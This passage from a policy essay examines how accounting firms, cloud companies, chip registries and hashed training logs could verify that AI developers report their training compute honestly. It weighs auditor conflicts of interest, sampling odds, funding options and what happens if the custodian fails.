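Besides the Gujarat trial, they cite research on car emissions tests. Garages with more opportunities to sell drivers other services were more likely to pass cars that broke the limits, and drivers tended not to return to garages that had failed their cars. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient at places they had inspected before. The emissions evidence is especially useful because a car either meets the limit or doesn't, whereas two honest accountants can disagree about a company's profit.

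The difficulty is that there is little precedent for a regulator choosing private auditors. Raji and colleagues surveyed 13 audit systems, almost all of them American, covering areas from organic food labels to nursing homes. In every system with private auditors, the audited company chose and paid them, and regulators chose the auditor only where it was a public body. South Korea does have a regulator choose private auditors, with mixed results.

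The best reply is the Gujarat experiment, where the combination worked once the researchers added fixed pay and repeat measurements. A government could try the same package more cheaply on compute records than on company accounts, because it would have only a handful of developers to cover. However, such a small market would also leave it few accounting firms to choose from.

### When the government should do the checking

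*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine high-risk audit systems, including aviation safety, cybersecurity at nuclear plants and company accounts, to work out when private auditors are suitable. Public bodies did more of the auditing where the information was sensitive, compliance was costly to verify, the risks were uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm, and also in industries with few companies. Stein and colleagues would let a company choose its own auditor only where the risks are well understood and the tests are standardised.

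Company accounts came near the bottom of the scale. Bad accounts do less harm to outsiders than a reactor accident, the information is less sensitive, and an auditor can check it without long trials. The heavy use of private firms in accounting is therefore a weak precedent for more dangerous subjects.

Stein and colleagues did not rate audits of compute, but their conditions suggest dividing the records. Counting chips is a standard task and reveals little, so a private firm could do it. Examining a training transcript exposes the developer's most valuable secrets and has no settled method, so a public body or experts it appoints would be better suited.

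The study shows who audits each industry, but not how well. For example, a government may have taken over aviation safety after crashes and kept the job out of habit. Public bodies are also slow to hire, and a government that held the records could use them for purposes the developers never agreed to. Stein and colleagues accept that public bodies are less flexible, but argue that the workload is manageable because there are few developers. They would let governments appoint private experts to help. They note that many publicly appointed auditors also have consulting businesses. The same conflict of interest was behind PwC's misuse of Australia's tax plans.

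### Records that stay with the cloud company

Much of the information is already in cloud companies' billing systems. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose legally requiring these companies to keep it, check who their large customers are and report suspected breaches. To protect privacy, a company might send the government nothing until it had reasonable grounds for suspicion.

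The method starts with the chips each customer rented and for how long, which sets an upper limit on the size of any single training run without anyone looking at the customer's code. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 FLOP needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. Using the chip's usual peak speed, the figure is nearer 38,000. At either number, a cloud company would have very few customers to watch.

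A developer could try to avoid notice by spreading a run over several cloud companies. If it did 4 × 10^25 FLOP at each of three, none would see a total above the threshold, although the whole run would come to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Heim and colleagues therefore want cloud companies to record the computing speed available to a customer as well as the total computation used. A customer renting 40,000 chips stands out even if it leaves after a month. Banks look for a similar trick, in which criminals split a large deposit into small ones.

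The best objection again comes from the proposal's supporters. Heim and colleagues see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" where the cloud company and the developer are partners or the same firm. The sums have grown since they wrote. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes at least $269 billion for compute to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also resell its models. Even spread over ten years, that is about $27 billion a year, far more than any auditor earns from a client.

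Heim and colleagues propose licences for cloud companies, spot checks, a whistleblower scheme and rules keeping providers and customers independent of each other. Spot checks need an examiner who does not depend on the cloud company. An accounting firm could do them without moving the records.

### A chip registry and a store of hashes

A government could instead set up a chip registry modeled on land registries. Chipmakers would enter each chip's identifier, the buyer and seller would both confirm every sale, and owners would report large rentals and losses. The registry could also hold a refundable deposit on each chip. If the deposit were 5% and each chip cost $30,000, an owner of 50,000 chips could lose $75 million if inspectors could not find them.

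Such a registry would show who has the chips but not how they have been used. That is enough to enforce some rules. Baker and colleagues point out that enforcing a limit on how much compute anyone may own requires only declarations of ownership and a search for undeclared clusters. Enforcing a law based on the size of a training run also requires usage records.

The opposite approach is to record everything the chips do but give the outsider almost none of it. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya) describes such a system for an agreement between rival countries. Devices on the network cables would hash the traffic between servers. The other country would receive only the signed hashes, while the chips' owner kept the data. Inspectors would later choose some hashes at random, and the owner would have to put the matching data into a sealed computer that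 reported only an answer in an agreed form.

As in DeAngelo's theory, the deterrent is the risk of getting caught. A cheat who needs to stay hidden has to get past every inspection.

These methods reduce the need for trust but don't remove it. Cankaya still relies on guards, controls on who enters the building and inspections of the cables. A mismatch could come from a hidden training run, a software fault or a cosmic ray that changed one bit of memory. The deterrent would weaken if cheats could always blame a malfunction, but treating every fault as cheating would soon wreck the agreement. Cankaya proposes testing the system for common false alarms and agreeing in advance on how to investigate a mismatch.

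The more immediate objection is that nobody can install such a system yet. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that countries cannot currently verify rules about the computations inside each other's data centres. It says this could change within a few years if governments invested in special hardware and built a data centre that all sides had inspected. In the meantime, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that physical inspections can often replace the missing technology. Somebody would therefore have to count chips and read meters for several years.

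### How much a custodian would depend on each developer

Accounting firms could supply the inspectors, but first a government would want to know how much they stood to lose by displeasing a developer. Brundage and colleagues note that other industries often treat a client as a threat to independence when it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. If a custodian has *n* developers that pay equal fees, and earns a share *x* of its revenue from other work, then

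share of revenue from each developer = (1 − *x*) ÷ *n*

If six developers paid equal fees and the custodian had no other work, each would provide 16.7% of its revenue, which is over both limits. A seventh would bring the share down to 14.3%. To get below 10%, the custodian would need at least 11 clients paying equal fees, or, if it had only six, more than 40% of its revenue from other work. In practice the fees would not be equal. If they were proportional to the number of chips, a developer with 30% of the chips would provide 30% of the custodian's fees.

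Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI might need a higher limit because there are so few leading developers. A higher limit would be easier to meet, but it would not make the custodian any less dependent. Paying the custodian from a fund would address that dependence more directly.

A Big Four firm passes the test easily. KPMG, the smallest of the four, has annual worldwide revenue of roughly $40 billion, so a $50 million compute contract would be about 0.125% of it. But Enron's fees were only about 0.5% of Andersen's revenue. If the $50 million went to an office with revenue of $400 million, under a partner whose clients paid $60 million in total, the contract would be 12.5% of the office's revenue and 83% of the partner's business.

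The limit should therefore apply to offices and partners as well as whole firms. A partner who works only on compute records would always exceed it, so the firm could pay that partner a salary that does not depend on any developer's fees and have someone outside the office decide on promotions.

### What the Big Four already sell to AI companies

Business ties are a greater obstacle for the Big Four than revenue. The table below lists audits disclosed in the annual reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD filed in 2025, and other ties that the accounting firms themselves announced.

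| Firm | Audits | Other ties |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | Microsoft | Said in October 2025 that it would make Anthropic's Claude available to more than 470,000 staff |
| EY | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, AMD | Launched an AI platform built with Nvidia in March 2025 |
| KPMG | None of the six | Agreed in 2023 to spend $2 billion over five years on Microsoft's cloud and AI services |
| PwC | Nvidia | Became OpenAI's first reseller in May 2024 |

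The list is far from complete, but each of the Big Four has a link to Anthropic or one of its main suppliers. Deloitte is an Anthropic customer, EY audits Amazon and Alphabet, KPMG has its agreement with Microsoft, and PwC audits Nvidia. A rule against all such ties would bar all four firms from holding Anthropic's records.

Existing independence rules help produce this pattern. An auditor may not go into business with a company it audits, so the firms look for partners among companies they don't audit. A large AI company is therefore likely to be an audit client of one Big Four firm and a business partner of several others.

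A firm that buys Claude for its staff loses little by angering Anthropic if it can switch to another model, but a reseller earns money when the developer's products do well and may have advised its own clients to rely on them. A sensible rule would ban resale, joint products and advice on AI strategy, and require firms to disclose ordinary purchases. Large firms might find the ban too expensive, since they probably earn more from selling AI advice than they would from holding compute records.

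The firm that audits a developer's accounts would be a convenient custodian because it already sees the invoices for chips and electricity. But a dispute over one training run could also put its audit fees at risk. If it earned $30 million a year from auditing the accounts and $5 million from the compute records, it could lose all $35 million. Smaller firms have fewer ties to developers, but the weaker inspection results of BDO and Grant Thornton are a reason for caution.

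### Whether accountants can check a training log

Accountants already have the skills to check the counts, bills and meter readings behind a training log, but they would need help judging how much useful work the chips did.

In principle, a checker could estimate how many operations the chips performed by multiplying the energy they used by the number of operations they perform per unit of energy. But according to Baker and colleagues, this efficiency depends on the type of calculation and on the chip's clock speed, temperature and wear. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, the chips' output varied by 1–2% with the time of day. Variation that small would hardly affect the estimate, but a deliberate change to the work could affect it a great deal.

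Suppose, in an example from Baker and colleagues, that one server can do either 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, and another can do either 200 of A or 100 of B. The developer declares that it ran A on the first server and B on the second, completing 100 units of each. It actually ran B on the first and A on the second, completing 200 units of each, so it can produce the declared results and still have 100 undeclared units of each job. If both jobs used the same amount of electricity on each server, the meter readings would match the false declaration. An accountant might not ask, as an engineer would, why the developer had given each server the job it did worse.

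Few such engineers are available to hire. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that organisations specialising in safety evaluations of the most advanced AI employed only a few hundred people full time. A Big Four firm could pay well enough to recruit some of them, or could hire a specialist organisation. Brundage and colleagues warn that a lead auditor might then merely put its name to a subcontractor's work. The lead auditor could also ignore the specialists, as happened at Andersen. Requiring both the lead auditor and the specialists to sign the findings would reduce these risks.

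Accounting firms have also struggled outside accounting for reasons largely unrelated to technical skill. Raji and colleagues cite a study of PwC's factory monitoring, which found that the firm's audits had missed several major violations. The study attributed this partly to managers who screened the documents and workers before the auditors saw them. A developer could screen its logs and engineers in the same way. The checker should therefore choose the samples, and only after the developer can no longer change them.

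### One training run from deposit to release

The run of 50,000 H100s for 58 days at 40% utilisation, which reaches 10^26 FLOP, illustrates how the parts of this process could work together. No law yet requires it, and the deadlines and sample sizes are only examples.

1. *Registration.* Before the run starts, the custodian checks the 50,000 serial numbers against a chip register. It arranges for the cloud company and the electricity supplier to send their figures directly, without passing them through the developer.
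2. *Deposit.* Every hour, the developer's computers produce a hash of the latest logs and any saved weights, and send it to the custodian, which records the time. The developer keeps the logs and weights. At the end it sends a summary showing the chips, the dates, the chip-hours, the utilisation and the total FLOP.
3. *Second copy.* The custodian immediately sends each hash to another organisation, outside its control. It does the same with hashes of its own working papers, including any objections from its specialists. At the end it sends copies of the summary and the working papers themselves.
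4. *Random checks.* A regulator assigns a second team, which picks 60 of the run's 1,392 hours at random. The developer has to produce the logs for those hours, and the team checks them against the hashes and the outside meter readings. It also counts chips without warning and reruns a few short segments of training on a sealed computer.
5. *Estimate.* The accountants and the technical specialists agree on a range for the total and sign it. If they cannot agree, the range has to include both of their estimates.
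6. *Release.* The custodian must notify the regulator within 14 days if the top of the range is above 10^26, or if it cannot explain more than 5% of the chip-hours. It has no choice in the matter, and the developer gets a copy at the same time. The notice contains the range and the reason but no logs.

If the developer had falsified 5% of the hourly records, the second team would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them in a sample of 60 (1 − 0.95^60). If 1% were falsified, the team would need to sample about 300 records for the same chance. Falsifying 1% of the records would rarely matter unless the run was very close to the threshold. These figures hold only if the team recognises a false record when it sees one.

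The range in step 5 matters most when a developer declares a total just under the limit. Suppose it had claimed 36% utilisation, which gives a total of 9 × 10^25 FLOP. If the specialists thought 45% was possible, the top of the range would be 1.1 × 10^26, over the limit, and the custodian would have to send a notice. The notice would not be an accusation. Baker and colleagues suggest that an inspector with ambiguous evidence should first ask for an explanation and then, if necessary, investigate the suspicious site more intensively. The regulator could need separate approval, for instance from a judge, to see the logs themselves.

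Keeping the raw data may also cause problems, because it could include medical records or other material that somebody wants deleted. Baker and colleagues propose that the checker use the hashes to choose which pieces the developer must keep, without seeing their contents. The developer could then delete the rest. But a developer that learned the choice too early might tamper with data from the hours the checker had not picked.

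| Step | Past failure it addresses | What still needs trust |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Debts that Enron kept outside its accounts | Nobody has left a building off the register |
| Deposit | Files that KPMG and Deloitte Brazil improved before inspections | The logs were true when the developer made them |
| Second copy | Andersen's shredding | The two organisations do not work together to replace the records |
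| Random checks | False pollution readings in Gujarat | The second team is competent, honest and discreet |
| Estimate | The specialists whom Andersen's Houston partners overruled | The specialists' view of utilisation |
| Release | Waste Management's private promises to correct its accounts | The regulator acts on the notice |

The deposit also helps prevent leaks like those in Australia, since staff who never receive a secret cannot use it to win business. The second team sees some logs, so it would need to work on the developer's premises, on computers that record every file it opens.

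The custodian would hold very little. A common type of hash takes up 32 bytes, so one for each of the 1,392 hours comes to about 45 kilobytes. The custodian would also hold the summaries and working papers, but no weights, code or data for anyone to steal. This removes much of the worry about trusting an accounting firm with compute records. There is also much less reason to choose one as the keeper, since a public archive could store hashes just as well. Accountants' skills are useful mainly in registration and in the checks that involve counts, bills and meters.

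### Who should pay

If the *developer* pays, the government can start quickly and spend nothing, but the custodian has a reason to keep its client happy. A fixed trigger for release helps, because the custodian cannot agree to stay silent about a total above the limit. The developer would then concentrate its pressure on the estimate, because a slightly lower utilisation figure could keep the total under the limit.

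With a *levy* on chips, the fee a developer pays would not depend on what the custodian finds. Suppose the system costs $60 million a year and the register lists six million chips. Owners would pay $10 a chip, so a developer with 500,000 chips would pay $5 million. Owners would have a small extra reason to leave chips off the register, though $10 is trivial compared with the price of a chip. The main danger would be that whoever controls the fund could punish a strict custodian by cutting its budget. Multi-year contracts would make that harder.

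*Insurers* have a strong interest in accurate information about risk, as Brundage and colleagues point out, and would gain nothing from flattering a developer. But they are better suited to safety audits than to compute records. An insurer wants to know how likely a model is to cause a claim, and may not care whether training took 9 × 10^25 or 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Some insurers have also begun to exclude AI harms from their policies, and an uninsured developer would have no insurer to pay for the checks.

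Government money makes the custodian independent of developers but exposes it to yearly budget fights. Stein and colleagues recommend funding AI audits with a mix of public money and industry fees. For compute records, the strongest arrangement seems to be a levy set by a formula in law, with a regulator assigning the custodian. This combines the PCAOB's protection from audit firms with the change that worked in Gujarat. The evidence is indirect, because nobody has tried this arrangement for compute.

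### If the custodian fails

An accounting firm might stop holding compute records because of bankruptcy, a criminal charge or the loss of its licence. It might also withdraw from the work, as Mazars did with crypto companies, or sell the business to a buyer with interests in AI. A developer could replace a lost hash with a new one, but nobody would know whether the new hash matched the original file.

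The second copy solves most of this problem if the organisation holding it has the legal right to use it. A law could state that the records never belong to the custodian, so that creditors cannot seize them and a buyer does not acquire them with the business. It could also require the custodian to set aside enough money for six months of work and to practise a handover every year, since the successor might otherwise discover too late that it could not read the files.

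The summaries and working papers need encryption, and the key can be split into five parts so that any three will open the archive but two will not. The custodian, the regulator, a court, a public archive and a foreign partner could each hold one part. The archive could still be opened if two holders were lost, but not if three were. Any three holders who conspired could read it in secret.

Finding a successor could be harder than moving the files. If one of the four firms collapsed, some of the other three might audit the developer or resell its products, and the government would be tempted to hastily waive its conflict-of-interest rules. A public body could take over for a few months instead. It could continue to receive hashes without accountants, but it would have to hire or borrow inspectors to count chips. Deadlines for notices should continue to run during the handover, because otherwise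 a developer with something to hide would benefit from the collapse.
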